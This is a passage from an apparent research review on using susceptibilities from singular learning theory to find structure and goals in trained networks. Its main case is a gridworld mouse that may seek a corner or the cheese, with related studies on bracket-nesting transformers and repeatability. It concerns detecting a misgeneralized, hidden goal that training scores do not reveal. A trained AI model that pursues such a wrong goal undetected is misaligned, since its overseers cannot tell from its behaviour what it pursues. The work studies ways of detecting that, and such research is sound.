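This has the same form as the mixture of general text and code, so the same covariance formula applies. These experiments changed only the starting states, though researchers could also change the reward or the effects of actions.

They divided the network's 197,444 weights into six components:

| Component | What it does | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional block 1 | Detects patterns in the grid | 9,728 |
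| Convolutional block 2 | Combines them into larger patterns | 41,632 |
| Convolutional block 3 | Combines them further | 46,240 |
| Feedforward layer 1 | Turns the result into 256 numbers | 33,024 |
| Feedforward layer 2 | Transforms those numbers | 65,792 |
| Policy layer | Scores the four moves | 1,028 |

Each saved copy of the network has 87,120 susceptibilities, one for each pairing of the 14,520 states with the six components. The grid is small enough to calculate regret exactly, so the only randomness comes from sampling the weights.

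The observable, φ, is the rise in overall regret when only one component varies. Elliott and colleagues take a positive susceptibility to mean that the component's effective complexity would increase if the state became more common, and a negative one to mean that it would decrease. They say "effective" because the true learning coefficient usually stays the same when the data change very slightly.

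The formula for their estimate gives a more concrete way to read the sign:

χ ≈ ⟨φ⟩_C · ⟨G_s − G⟩ − ⟨φ·(G_s − G)⟩_C

⟨ ⟩_C is an average over samples in which only the component varies, and ⟨ ⟩ is an average over samples in which the whole network varies. Suppose that varying the component raises regret by 0.05 on average. For a state where the mouse's behaviour is fragile, G_s − G might average 0.3 when the whole network varies and 0.05 when only the component does. If φ and G_s − G are uncorrelated in the component samples, the susceptibility is 0.05 × 0.3 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125. For a robust state where the averages are −0.3 and −0.05, it is −0.0125.

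A high susceptibility therefore tends to indicate a state where small changes to the weights easily disrupt the mouse's behavior. The measurements fit this reading. Early in the cheese-seeking stage, states in directions with higher susceptibilities also had higher average regret over the local posterior. The correlation averaged 0.87 across 30 runs at alpha = 0.6, and 0.77 across 20 runs at alpha = 1.

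### Easy and hard states

The main experiments used alpha = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98. As in the stagewise paper by Elliott and colleagues, a typical mouse first moved up or left at random, then sought the corner, then the cheese.

In 4,235 of the states, the mouse can reach the cheese by moving only up and left. These are the easy states, since a corner-seeking mouse already handles them. The other 10,285 states are hard because they need at least one move down or right. The table gives the standard deviation of the susceptibilities in ten runs.

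| Point in training | Spread | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left | 0.00035 | Easy states stand apart, and most hard states are near zero |
| Corner-seeking | 0.0031 | The same pattern, now mainly in the convolutional blocks |
| Start of cheese-seeking | 0.0119 | Hard states form a separate cluster with large positive values |
| End of training | 0.0022 | The two clusters have moved closer together |

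In the up-or-left stage, the mouse's moves don't depend on what it sees, and the convolutional blocks, which process the grid, account for only 1.2 per cent of the variation in susceptibilities. It therefore seems surprising that the susceptibilities already separate the easy states from the hard ones. Elliott and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has some latent geometric understanding of its environment before its behaviour reflects any.

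Rewards alone can explain this result. A mouse that moves only up and left gets no reward from a hard state, and small changes to its weights will rarely alter that. G_s is then constant, so it cancels out of the formula for the susceptibility, and all such states must have the same susceptibility wherever the cheese is. The easy states would differ from the hard ones in susceptibility even if the policy were just four fixed probabilities, with no access to the grid. So the pattern reflects the geometry of the environment, which the network need not represent. The same argument applies to the corner-seeking stage, when the mouse still gets no reward from hard states.

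### Removing the streak states

In the up-or-left stage, a few hard states had susceptibilities that were not near zero. On the plots, these states formed thin lines that Elliott and colleagues call streaks. In one streak, the cheese is directly below the top-left corner and the mouse starts somewhere in the top row. In the other, the cheese is directly to the right of that corner and the mouse starts somewhere in the leftmost column. The vector of a state's six susceptibilities had an average length of 0.0014 for streak states, compared with 0.00036 for other hard states.

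The researchers suspected that these states help the mouse learn to seek cheese. To test this, they trained 100 mice without these states and, as a control, another 100 without the mirror-image states around the bottom-right corner.

| Training | Runs | Cheese-seeking by update 5,000 | Cheese-seeking by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Without the control states | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% |
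| Without the streak states | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% |

Removing the streak states has a large effect, even though there are only about 20 of them and they make up less than 0.1 per cent of training episodes at alpha = 0.6. The final figures have 95 per cent confidence intervals of 58 to 76 per cent without the streak states and 83 to 95 per cent without the control states, which don't overlap. The susceptibilities correctly identified states that matter for later learning.

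A likely reason is that one mistaken move can earn the reward in the streak states. A mouse that moves up and left ends up in the top-left corner, where it keeps bumping into the walls. If the cheese is just below the corner, a single slip downwards reaches it. If the mouse has a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping down at each step, it has about a 5 per cent chance of getting the cheese within 50 steps in the corner. When it does, training makes moves down more likely. If the cheese is in the middle of the grid, one slip is rarely enough.

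If this explanation is right, researchers could find the same states by calculating how much a few random slips from each one would improve the return. The control doesn't test it, because an up-or-left mouse doesn't wait in the bottom-right corner. A better control would remove other states in which a slip often leads to the cheese. Either way, the experiment shows which episodes help a mouse acquire cheese-seeking, but it doesn't locate cheese-seeking in the network once the mouse has learned it.

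### A separate cluster when cheese-seeking begins

When the mouse starts to seek the cheese everywhere, the susceptibilities of the hard states jump to large positive values and form their own cluster, while those of the easy states stay near or below zero. The mouse now does about equally well from both kinds of state, so the difference in susceptibility no longer matches a difference in reward.

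Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network uses different "subroutines" for the two kinds of state. In the simplest case, the network would check which kind of state it was in, then use one set of weights for easy states and another for hard ones. Both sets could produce perfect behaviour even if the one for easy states were simpler. Making easy states more common would then give the simpler subroutine more importance and lower the network's effective complexity. The researchers have in mind a looser arrangement than this clean split, in which some weights matter much more for some states than for others.

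On this view, the routine for easy states is left over from the corner-seeking stage, and the network adds a more complex one for hard states. Later in training, the clusters move closer together and the learning coefficient falls, which could mean that the network is gradually replacing the two routines with a single simpler one. Across ten runs, the distance between the clusters and the learning coefficient had an average correlation of 0.95 as both fell. The correlation was only 0.54 when the researchers divided the distance by the spread within the clusters, so much of the apparent merging occurs because all the susceptibilities shrink.

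### Favoured directions without a favoured corner

At alpha = 1, where the cheese is equally likely to be in any cell, Elliott and colleagues found that most networks still treat one or two directions differently from the rest. The mouse has no reason to learn corner-seeking first in this setting, so the clusters should have disappeared if they came only from an earlier corner-seeking stage.

To look for this, they considered states where the cheese is in a straight line from the mouse, so the mouse has to go in just one direction (up, down, left or right). They call a direction distinguished if almost all of its states have lower susceptibilities than almost all of the states where the mouse has to go diagonally, meaning that the 99th percentile for the direction is below the 1st percentile for the diagonals. They used susceptibilities for the second feedforward layer after 2,000 updates.

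Of 101 networks, 79.2 per cent had one or two distinguished directions. Left was distinguished in 21.8 per cent of the networks, up in 19.8 per cent, and right and down in 29.7 per cent each. No direction dominated, as one would expect if the training task favoured none.

Which direction is distinguished seems to depend mainly on the network's random starting weights. The researchers took two networks with different distinguished directions and trained new copies of each from its original starting weights, changing only the random sampling of episodes. The copies had the same distinguished direction as their original. Physicists call this kind of effect spontaneous symmetry breaking, in which a system settles into one of several equally good arrangements. For example, a pencil balanced on its point has to fall in some direction, even if nothing favours that direction over the others.

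Training data can also influence which direction becomes distinguished. When the researchers started an extra 20 per cent of episodes with the cheese directly to the left of the mouse, left became the only distinguished direction in 60 of 100 runs, compared with 12.9 per cent of runs under uniform training. With an extra 30 per cent, the figure rose to 77 of 100. The researchers measured the susceptibilities of all these networks with uniform starting states to rule out an effect of the sampling procedure, so the extra episodes must have changed the networks themselves.

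### Steering the mouse away from the cheese

If susceptibilities reflect something real about how a network works, they should predict the results of a different kind of measurement. Elliott and colleagues tested this with activation steering. They recorded a layer's activations, a, for some position of the cheese. Then they moved the cheese to the mirror-image position on the other side of the mouse and recorded the new activations, a_M. Finally, they replaced the original activations with

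a + s·(a_M − a)

and looked for the smallest scale s at which the mouse's preferred move was no longer towards the cheese. At s = 0 nothing changes. At s = 1 the layer has exactly the activations it would have if the cheese were on the other side.

The researchers expected a more specialized routine to be harder to disrupt, so for each network they compared the average threshold for distinguished directions with the average for the other straight directions. They had suitable measurements for 79 of the networks trained at alpha = 1.

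| Layer | Average difference in threshold | Networks where distinguished directions were harder to steer |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional block 1 | −0.025 | 37% |
| Convolutional block 2 | +0.009 | 54% |
| Convolutional block 3 | +0.073 | 68% |
| Feedforward layer 1 | +0.080 | 72% |
| Feedforward layer 2 | +0.076 | 76% |

At the second feedforward layer, the average difference was 6.67 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the difference is modest. An extra 0.076 is less than 8 per cent of the way from the original activations to the mirrored ones, and about a quarter of the networks showed no difference or the opposite one. In the first convolutional block, distinguished directions were slightly easier to steer.

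This is good evidence that susceptibilities reflect a real property of the networks, because one method disturbs weights and the other disturbs activations. The finding also held under other rules for deciding which directions were distinguished. But a steering threshold measures how much incorrect information about the cheese it takes to change the network's move. It doesn't show that the network has a separate routine for that direction, or that anyone has changed what the mouse pursues.

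### Results that conflict with separate routines

Elliott and colleagues report several results that they can't explain. By the end of training at alpha = 1, the susceptibilities showed distinguished directions in only 2 of 97 networks, compared with 80 of 101 earlier. Yet the directions that had been distinguished early were still harder to steer than the others, and the average difference had grown from 0.076 to 0.127. If the network had merged its routines into one, all directions should have been about equally hard to steer by then. Either the susceptibilities stopped reflecting a feature that was still there, or susceptibilities and steering measure different things.

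The researchers also compared networks that had gone through the corner-seeking stage with networks that had skipped it. They used alpha = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, because 25 of the 104 runs at these settings went straight from moving up or left to seeking cheese. If corner-seeking leaves behind a robust routine for easy states, the networks that skipped it should show a smaller difference between easy and hard directions. They showed a larger one:

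| Difference in steering threshold, easy minus hard directions | Went through corner-seeking | Skipped corner-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Start of cheese-seeking | 0.111 | 0.193 |
| End of training | 0.176 | 0.297 |

The susceptibilities gave only weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. At the end of training, states needing both an up and a left move stood out more in the networks that had gone through corner-seeking. However, these networks had also started cheese-seeking later, which left less time for the clusters to merge. When Elliott and colleagues compared all the networks 6,000 updates after they began to seek cheese, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.15), though a weak correlation with the time spent corner-seeking remained. They could not determine from their measurements whether the inherited routine is real but disappears quickly, or whether the clusters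 are a temporary effect of having just learned something new.

Another difficulty is that at alpha = 0.5, moving up or left was harder to disrupt than moving down or right in nearly all networks, including those where the susceptibilities didn't single out up or left. The researchers tested whether susceptibilities add anything to the rule that easy directions are harder to steer. In 64 networks at the start of the cheese-seeking stage, this rule explained 25.0 per cent of the variation in steering thresholds, after adjusting for the number of predictors. Adding susceptibilities measured on the training distribution of starting states made no significant difference, but adding those measured with uniform starting states raised the figure to 28.0 per cent.

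That improvement is real but small. The susceptibilities did better in 52 networks trained at alpha = 0.6. At the start of cheese-seeking in these networks, the uniform susceptibilities alone scored better on the statistical criterion for comparing models than any combination that included the simple rule.

### Whether the clusters are a goal

A cheese-seeking mouse heads for the cheese from both easy and hard states. The clusters divide its starting positions, but the mouse pursues the same outcome in each. Mice trained at alpha = 1 also have distinguished directions, although their training never rewarded a particular direction or corner. So a cluster doesn't identify a goal, and two clusters in one network are not evidence of two goals.

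The overall pattern distinguishes a corner-seeking mouse from a cheese-seeking one, because susceptibilities in the hard states are near zero for the corner-seeking mouse and large and positive for the cheese-seeking mouse. In principle, researchers could use this difference to classify a mouse whose behaviour they hadn't seen, but calculating the susceptibility of a hard state requires G_s, which already shows whether the mouse reaches the cheese from there. So the method still can't recognize the wrong goal without testing the mouse in the situations where that goal would matter.

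### Separate routines or fragile new skills

The clusters could still be evidence of separate routines, a possibility that is easier to study in systems whose workings are fully known. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) reports susceptibilities for 38,019 very simple machines. Each machine reads a string of symbols from left to right, changing its internal state as it goes, and accepts the string if it contains an A or a 0. All the machines gave the same answers on a finite set of test strings but reached them in different ways. In some machines, accepted and rejected strings passed through some of the same intermediate states, while in others they never did.

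Snikkers and colleagues proved that separate paths for accepted and rejected strings limit the patterns in a machine's table of susceptibilities. In the section of the table that covers accepted strings and the parts of the machine that handle rejected ones, every row is a combination of at most two patterns. The same is true of the section for rejected strings and the parts that handle accepted ones. In their estimates, a machine had separate paths exactly when some division of its states produced this result. Susceptibilities can therefore reveal separate paths that the machines' answers don't.

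They also proved that relabelling a machine's symbols and states rearranges its table of susceptibilities in the same way. If a similar result holds for the mouse, swapping rows and columns throughout its network would rearrange its susceptibilities among the starting states. Two mice that seek opposite corners could then have different tables even though their learning coefficients are the same, because each susceptibility in the table is labelled with its starting state.

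The evidence for separate routines in the mouse is much weaker. Each component in the simple machines is a single entry in the table of rules, but a component in the mouse is a whole layer or block with up to 65,792 weights, which two routines could easily share. At the start of the cheese-seeking stage, one pattern typically accounts for more than 95 per cent of the variation in the mouse's susceptibilities, and it mostly involves the convolutional blocks. The two clusters therefore differ mainly in how strongly the same blocks respond, so they don't show that the mouse uses different blocks for easy and hard states.

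A simpler explanation is that the mouse has only just learned to move down and right, so disturbing the weights disrupts those moves first. The sampling settings make this plausible. Elliott and colleagues set nβ to 1,000, and in one typical run the estimated learning coefficient was 475 at the start of the cheese-seeking stage. The coefficient is nβ times the average rise in regret, so the sampled networks had on average about 0.475 more regret than the trained one. An ideal corner-seeking mouse has about 0.37 more regret than an optimal mouse at this value of alpha, so the sampled networks did worse on average than a mouse that had never learned to seek cheese.

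The damage was also uneven in the same run, where the sampled networks' average regret had a standard deviation of 0.26 across the four straight directions. If the sampled networks often lose their new skill and keep the older one, the hard states will form a separate cluster even if a single routine handles all directions. In 30 runs at alpha = 0.6, the coefficient typically fell to 36 per cent of its initial value by the end of the cheese-seeking stage. The same amount of disturbance then did much less damage, which would also bring the clusters together.

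This explanation also fits the steering results at the start of cheese-seeking. The same weights could make a network strongly prefer up when the cheese is above it but only slightly prefer down when the cheese is below it. A small disturbance to the weights or activations would then change the weaker preference first. To look for separate routines, researchers could try to damage the network so that it loses hard moves but keeps easy ones, then damage it differently to get the reverse. Success at both would be much better evidence of separate routines than a difference in robustness.

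The choice of starting states for the measurement may also contribute to the clusters. When Elliott and colleagues used uniform starting states to measure mice trained at alpha below 1, they no longer found the cluster consistently. Easy states make up 29 per cent of all states, but at alpha = 0.6 the mouse starts in one of them in 57.5 per cent of training episodes. Measuring regret on the training distribution therefore gives these states more weight, so the sampler tends to avoid changes that damage the mouse's behaviour in them. This would make easy states look more robust even in a network that handled every state the same way.

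### What the policy leaves out

Elliott and colleagues conclude that susceptibilities reveal structures "invisible from analysis of the policy itself". The evidence for this varies by stage. In the first two stages, the main pattern follows from which states yield reward, which anyone could find by running the mouse from each state. At the start of the cheese-seeking stage at alpha = 0.6, the mouse gets near-optimal rewards everywhere, but someone who had seen its earlier behaviour could guess which states would stand out in the susceptibilities.

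The results at alpha = 1 support the claim best. The networks behave almost identically but have different distinguished directions, and these predict how each network responds to steering. Returns alone wouldn't show this, but the policy might contain more information than the returns do. A mouse that chooses the right move with probability 0.999 gets almost the same reward as one that does so with probability 0.99999, but the second has a much stronger preference. Researchers could check whether the exact probabilities, or the order in which a network learned the four directions, predict its distinguished directions as well as susceptibilities do.

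The paper also lists more general limits. The method shares two limits of the theory, which describes Bayesian learning rather than gradient descent and excludes most environments with chance events. All the experiments used one small gridworld. The researchers chose sampling settings that gave well-behaved learning coefficients and didn't systematically test whether other settings would produce the same clusters. They also measured only one kind of observable and one kind of perturbation, and different choices could reveal other features of the network.

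The researchers also informally tried using the method in reverse. They calculated a change to the starting states that should alter the separation between the clusters, then trained new mice with that change, but the results weren't clear enough to pursue. In a simpler experiment, adding episodes with the cheese to the left did make "left" a distinguished direction. Researchers can therefore influence the structure, but they can't yet design training data that reliably reshape it.

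Larger agents would be harder to study. The researchers estimate that they used about 9,000 hours of graphics-card time to sample weights for this paper, compared with about 3,000 to train the mice. For a language model, calculating the loss on a sampled set of weights takes little more than running the model on some text. For an agent, estimating regret usually means letting it act through many complete episodes. The mouse's grid is small enough that the researchers could calculate regret exactly instead. They could also measure every starting state. In a larger environment they would have to choose a sample, which might leave out the states that would reveal a wrong goal.

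## Testing whether a measured structure is a goal

In their experiments on the mouse, Elliott and colleagues made starting states more common and tracked the rise in regret when one component varied. The theory also allows researchers to change what earns a reward or what each move does, and to track any quantity that depends on the weights, such as the probability that the mouse goes left. They also have to decide which networks to compare and how to check the result with an intervention. These choices determine whether a measurement can count as evidence of a goal.

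### Changing the reward or the effects of moves

Elliott and colleagues define susceptibilities for changes to the starting states, the reward, and the effects of moves, but they didn't use the last two in their experiments.

Suppose the mouse earns a small bonus, h·ρ, for certain moves, such as entering a particular cell. Let B(w) be the average amount of ρ that a mouse with weights w collects in an episode, discounted like the ordinary reward. The bonus lowers the regret by h·B(w), apart from a constant that is the same for all weights. The covariance formula then becomes

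χ = Cov(φ, B)

If φ is the probability of going left from some state, a positive value means that nearby networks that collect more of the bonus also tend to go left from there.

Changes to the reward and to the starting states give complementary information. Both act through a table that records how often a mouse starting in one state visits each other state, with later visits counting for less. The expected return is this table weighted by how often episodes start in each state and by the reward in each state. Elliott and colleagues suggest that one could study how the whole table responds. This would suit the search for goals, because the table describes where the mouse goes.

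Changes to the effects of moves are harder to study. Suppose each move has probability h of slipping, which means going in the opposite direction. An episode of eight moves has eight chances of a slip, so the regret doesn't change in proportion to h. A susceptibility captures only the first-order effect, which is the return lost to a single slip, summed over every point in the episode where it could happen. If the mouse starts eight steps from the cheese, a slip in open space adds two steps and reduces its return from 0.868 to 0.834. Researchers also have to know the rules to calculate the effect of changing them, and outside a simulation they often don't.

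With either kind of change, the sign of the susceptibility may no longer show whether the solution becomes more or less complex. That interpretation requires the trained network to stay at a minimum of the regret when the task changes slightly. A mouse that acts optimally from every starting state meets this condition, because it remains optimal however often each state occurs. But adding a bonus can violate the condition. If two routes to the cheese are equally short, even a tiny bonus on one makes it strictly better, so a mouse that takes the other is no longer at a minimum. The susceptibility still has a definite value, but we can infer little about complexity from it.

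### Responses that a lookup table would share

The version with changed moves resembles the definition in Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents*, which counts as an agent anything that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Because this definition concerns the policy, the closest match would track the mouse's action probabilities instead of the loss from one component. Elliott and colleagues mention action probabilities as a possible observable.

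One objection is that such a response belongs to the learning process, so even a lookup table would show it. A small example, worked out from the definitions, supports this objection. A mouse makes one decision, and the cheese is on its right. Its policy is a table with a single entry, p, the probability that it goes right. Its regret is 1 − p. If moves go the wrong way with probability h, the regret becomes (1 − 2h)(1 − p). With nβ = 10 and no pull towards the trained value, the average of p over the posterior is

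⟨p⟩ ≈ 1 − 1/(10(1 − 2h))

This is 0.9 when h is 0 and 0.875 when h is 0.1. The susceptibility, which is the rate of change at h = 0 divided by nβ, is −0.02. The table therefore has a nonzero susceptibility when its actions have different effects.

However, going right is still the best move when h is 0.1. The average falls because a wrong move does less harm, so the posterior gives wrong moves more probability. A mouse that wants cheese should turn round only if slips become more likely than correct moves, and a susceptibility describes changes far too small to cause that. The finished table, with p = 1, would keep choosing right even if every move went the wrong way. The susceptibility describes what a learner would tend to produce in a slightly different world, but a trained network may not be able to adapt to that world.

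The pattern of responses could be informative even if the existence of a response is not. Suppose a table has separate entries for two states, and its total regret is the sum of one term per entry. The local posterior is then a product of two independent distributions, so the regret in one state doesn't covary with the regret in the other. If a single weight instead controls the mouse's behaviour in both states, the two regrets rise and fall together. When each regret is the square of the weight that controls it, the correlation is 0 for the table and 1 for the shared weight.

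Researchers could look for such patterns by using the loss on individual examples as the observable. Elliott and Murfet call the result an influence matrix because it describes how making one example more common would change the loss on another. For the mouse, researchers should compare states with the cheese in different cells. The cheese doesn't move during an episode, so a table would use entirely different rows for the two states. If the cheese were in the same cell in both states, the mouse's routes might overlap, and the regrets could covary even in a table.

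The responses could differ. In the simulated magnet, Elliott and Murfet chose two spins in the same open region but near different parts of its boundary. One spin had a covariance of about 15 with the total spin of the upper region on the right and about 3 with that of the lower region. The other had covariances of about 4 and 13. Similarly, a single mechanism might matter more in some of the mouse's states than in others.

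A response shared across many positions of the cheese would be good evidence against a table with independent entries. If it were also confined to one small component, researchers would know where to intervene. But this would not be enough to establish a goal, because the rule that compares positions also uses the same few instructions wherever the cheese is, and a network that only outputs the cheese's location would also share weights across positions.

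### Two mice with perfect scores

The following thought experiment applies the definitions to two mice with the same architecture. One trained with the cheese always in the corner and seeks the corner. The other trained with the cheese in random cells and seeks the cheese. A researcher receives both sets of weights without labels and may measure them only at alpha = 0, where both mice have zero regret.

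The learning coefficient gives one number for each mouse. The numbers may differ, but the theory provides no way to tell which belongs to the cheese-seeker. The stage record would require copies saved during training. It might show an extra jump for the cheese-seeking mouse, but it wouldn't show what the mouse had started to seek.

Making each of the 120 starting positions more common in turn gives 720 susceptibilities per mouse, one for each combination of position and component. These describe which positions are easiest to disrupt. The two mice might have different patterns, but the researcher would again need mice with known goals to interpret those patterns.

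At alpha = 0, comparing a bonus for reaching the corner with a bonus for reaching the cheese can't test whether a measured structure is a goal, because the mouse always collects both bonuses or neither. The two bonuses change the regret in exactly the same way, so every observable in either mouse responds identically to both. A bonus in some other cell would show only how easily disturbing the weights sends the mouse there.

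Slips don't distinguish the goals either, because after a slip each mouse is in another familiar position and takes a shortest path to the corner. The disturbed networks might recover differently, but this would be a difference in robustness rather than in goals.

If a change in the task keeps the cheese in the corner, every episode gets the same return under both goals, so the change can't favour either one. A change that moves the cheese makes the measurement redundant, as it did for the hard states. The choice of observable has the same problem. The probability of moving towards cheese in another cell would distinguish the mice immediately, without a susceptibility.

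The most promising measurement uses a smaller component, the 144 weights in the first convolutional layer that process the part of the input marking the cheese. These weights form 16 pattern detectors, each with a 3 by 3 grid. If a mouse finds the corner from the walls, varying only these weights should do little to disrupt it, so their component learning coefficient should be low. The coefficient should be higher if the mouse relies on seeing the cheese.

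This test could still fail. The corner-seeking mouse saw cheese in the corner throughout its training, so its other weights may have adjusted to that constant input, and disturbing that input could cause errors. A difference between the mice would also show only what information each one uses, not what it pursues. Blanking out the cheese and seeing whether the mouse can still find the corner would give similar information with much less work.

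As in the earlier example with four cells, MEG can't distinguish the mice while the cheese stays in the corner. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their score can't exceed the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. For eight moves, this limit is 8·ln 4, or 11.09. A mouse that starts four cells below and four cells to the right of the corner has 70 equally short routes. The policy that best matches its behaviour chooses among these at random, so the score is 11.09 − ln 70 = 6.84. Both mice score 6.84 for seeking the cheese and 6.84 for seeking the corner.

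| Measurement at alpha = 0 | Expected result | Whether it identifies the cheese-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Learning coefficient | One number per mouse, possibly different | Only by comparison with mice whose goals are known |
| Stage record | Possibly an extra jump for the cheese-seeker | No, though it might show that something changed |
| Susceptibilities to starting positions | Two patterns of robustness, possibly different | Only by comparison with mice whose goals are known |
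| Susceptibilities to corner and cheese bonuses | The same response to both bonuses in each mouse | No |
| Susceptibility to slips | A measure of how well disturbed networks recover | Only by comparison with mice whose goals are known |
| Component coefficient of the weights that read the cheese | Probably higher for the cheese-seeker | Perhaps, if the corner-seeker ignores the cheese |
| MEG | 6.84 for both mice and both goals, from the position above | No |

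The comparison should use mice that trained on the same data for the same time but learned different behaviour. If all the corner-seekers trained with fixed cheese and all the cheese-seekers with moving cheese, a measurement could separate them by detecting how varied their training was. Some suitable mice already exist. Of the 105 that Elliott and colleagues trained at alpha = 0.6 as a baseline for the experiment on streak states, nine still hadn't learned to seek cheese by the end.

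The researcher should then fix a rule for labelling mice and apply it to new ones before anyone moves the cheese. Random guessing would label at least 15 of 20 mice correctly only about 2 per cent of the time. Success would mean the measurement predicts an outcome in situations it didn't include. No result on the mouse has yet shown this for a network with an unknown goal.

### Changing what forms by changing the data

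A prediction based on the structure could be correct even if the structure is only a side effect of the goal. Intervening on the structure would give stronger evidence. *Patterning* develops one such intervention, using susceptibilities to choose training data that should make a desired structure form.

The method runs the susceptibility calculation backwards. If dh is a small change in the mix of data and χ is the table of susceptibilities, the resulting change in the observables is χ·dh, apart from a constant factor. To produce a desired change dμ, researchers use

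dh = χ† · dμ

where χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ, which picks out the smallest suitable change in the data. For example, suppose an observable responds by three units to one kind of data and by four to another. To raise it by one unit, researchers could add 0.25 units of the second kind alone. The pseudo-inverse instead gives 0.12 of the first and 0.16 of the second, a smaller change overall if one measures its size as the length of a vector.

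Wang and Murfet first applied this to the induction circuit in the small language model with 3 million weights. They calculated susceptibilities for a large sample of training tokens and identified the tokens that fitted the circuit's pattern. Then they trained new models in which these tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual towards the loss, with four models per setting. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form when the tokens counted for nothing, and formed sooner when they counted for more. Ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models in which the tokens counted four times as much often had three.

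Susceptibilities identified which tokens to change. This is more useful than the unsurprising finding that a model doesn't learn to continue repeated phrases when it gets no credit for doing so. But removing the tokens also affected the models' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets, and all three altered weightings increased the loss on ordinary text. Collecting the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the original model.

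The second experiment in *Patterning* is closer to the problem of the two mice. Small transformers were trained to judge whether strings of up to 40 brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as ")(". A model could get a perfect training score either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, as moving the cheese does for the mouse.

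The researchers measured the susceptibilities of 30 models trained by Li and colleagues for 1,024 training strings. They compared the three models that most clearly checked nesting with the three that most clearly counted. The strings with the largest differences in one direction were "almost nested", meaning correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Those with large differences in the other direction included "almost equal" strings, whose numbers of opening and closing brackets differed by two. The nesting rule and the counting rule both reject almost nested and almost equal strings.

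The theory predicted that adding almost nested strings would make the nesting rule more complex and so favour counting. Adding almost equal strings should have done the reverse. The researchers trained 100 new models on each dataset.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | 0.497 |

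A model that checks nesting gets nearly all the omitted strings right, while one that counts gets nearly all of them wrong. When the researchers added more almost nested strings, all 100 models learned to count. Adding more almost equal strings increased the number of models that learned to check nesting. The two rules agree on all the added strings, yet adding them changed how the models generalized.

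The results supported the explanation less well than the prediction. As intended, the almost nested strings raised the learning coefficients of models that checked nesting and left those of the counting models nearly unchanged. The almost equal strings were supposed to raise the coefficients of the counting models, but they lowered the coefficients of both kinds of model, and those of the nesting models fell more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear approximation. The almost nested dataset, for example, replaced 36,600 of the 200,000 original strings. The study didn't include a dataset with an equally large but unrelated change, which would have helped rule out other explanations.

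This is still the best evidence that these measurements can help select between solutions with equal training scores. But the researchers already had examples of both solutions and had identified them by their behaviour on the omitted strings. Both solutions are also rules for classifying strings, and neither pursues an outcome.

The corresponding experiment on the mouse would keep the cheese in the corner and change only how often the mouse starts in each of the 120 positions. Researchers would measure known corner-seekers and cheese-seekers, find the positions where their susceptibilities differ most, and use those positions more or less often in new training runs. Then they would move the cheese and count how many mice followed it. If no mouse learned to seek cheese with the original frequencies, a failure to change the behaviour would be hard to interpret. It might be better to start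 by occasionally moving the cheese during training, at a value of alpha where some runs produce corner-seekers and others produce cheese-seekers.

The informal attempt by Elliott and colleagues instead targeted the separation between the clusters of easy and hard states, and its results were unclear. Those clusters occur within a mouse that already seeks cheese everywhere, so even a clear success would not have shown that the researchers could change its goal.

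Patterning also affects a network during training, whereas the redirection test requires editing a trained network. The steering experiments on the mouse don't pass that test either, because they only gave the network false information about the cheese.

### Repeating the measurement

A measurement that differs from one attempt to the next can't identify a goal. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) shows what a careful check might look like, although the experiment didn't involve susceptibilities or goals. A small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 97. Truong took 114 saved copies from 20 training runs and continued training each one with and without a temporary increase in weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights. The response was the difference in test loss between the two continuations after 500 steps.

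Truong repeated this three times for each copy, using different random orderings of the data. The variance was 0.1334 between copies and 0.0094 between repetitions, so differences between copies accounted for 93.4 per cent of the total. That share fell to 59 per cent after 1,000 steps and 53 per cent after 2,000. The immediate response was therefore a stable property of a network, but the longer-term response was much less stable.

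Next, Truong tested whether 15 measurements of the weights, activations and optimizer could predict the response. Within a training run, they predicted it with some success. Across runs, adding them to simpler measurements, such as the size of the weights and the loss, seemed to improve the matching of networks with similar responses by 16.1 per cent. Truong then took the information in the 15 measurements that the simpler ones couldn't account for and shuffled it between runs. The shuffled versions still produced a median improvement of 12.9 per cent, and 30 per cent of them did at least as well as the unshuffled data.

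Truong added an artificial signal to see how strong a signal had to be for this test to detect it. The test became reliable only when the signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the one in the real data. The result therefore rules out a strong signal of that kind, but not a weak one. It also comes from one small task and one type of disturbance.

The mouse experiments already include some repetition. Elliott and colleagues ran five sampling chains for each measurement, which checks the sampler. They also compared the copies they had retrained from the starting weights of two mice. On a scale where 0 means the same pattern of susceptibilities and 1 means unrelated patterns, the average distance was 0.024 between mice with the same starting weights and 0.971 between mice with different ones.

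The first figure suggests that the results are repeatable. The second shows that two networks with the same goal can have almost unrelated susceptibilities, since all these mice trained on the same task and learned to seek cheese. The researchers picked the original pair because its mice favoured opposite directions, so two ordinary mice might differ less. They also caution that starting weights may matter less in other environments, since the small grid and large batches left little room for chance during training. Even so, a proposed sign of cheese-seeking would have to appear in mice with many different starting weights.

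Truong's shuffling test suggests another control. Researchers could first predict each mouse's goal from its regret, learning coefficient, weight size and training time. They could then add the susceptibilities and check whether the predictions improve more than they do with shuffled susceptibilities. If researchers test many components and observables, one will probably separate the mice by chance, so the final check should use mice that weren't used to choose the measurement.

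The hardest control to design is a competent network without the goal. Besides the network that only reports where the cheese is, researchers could use one that predicts which way a cheese-seeking mouse will move. This network pursues nothing while its predictions are only shown on a screen, but if someone used them to steer a mouse, the same weights would implement a cheese-seeking policy. Measuring the weights alone can't detect that difference, so any claim about a goal also has to specify how the network's outputs affect the world.

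### Reward models and language models

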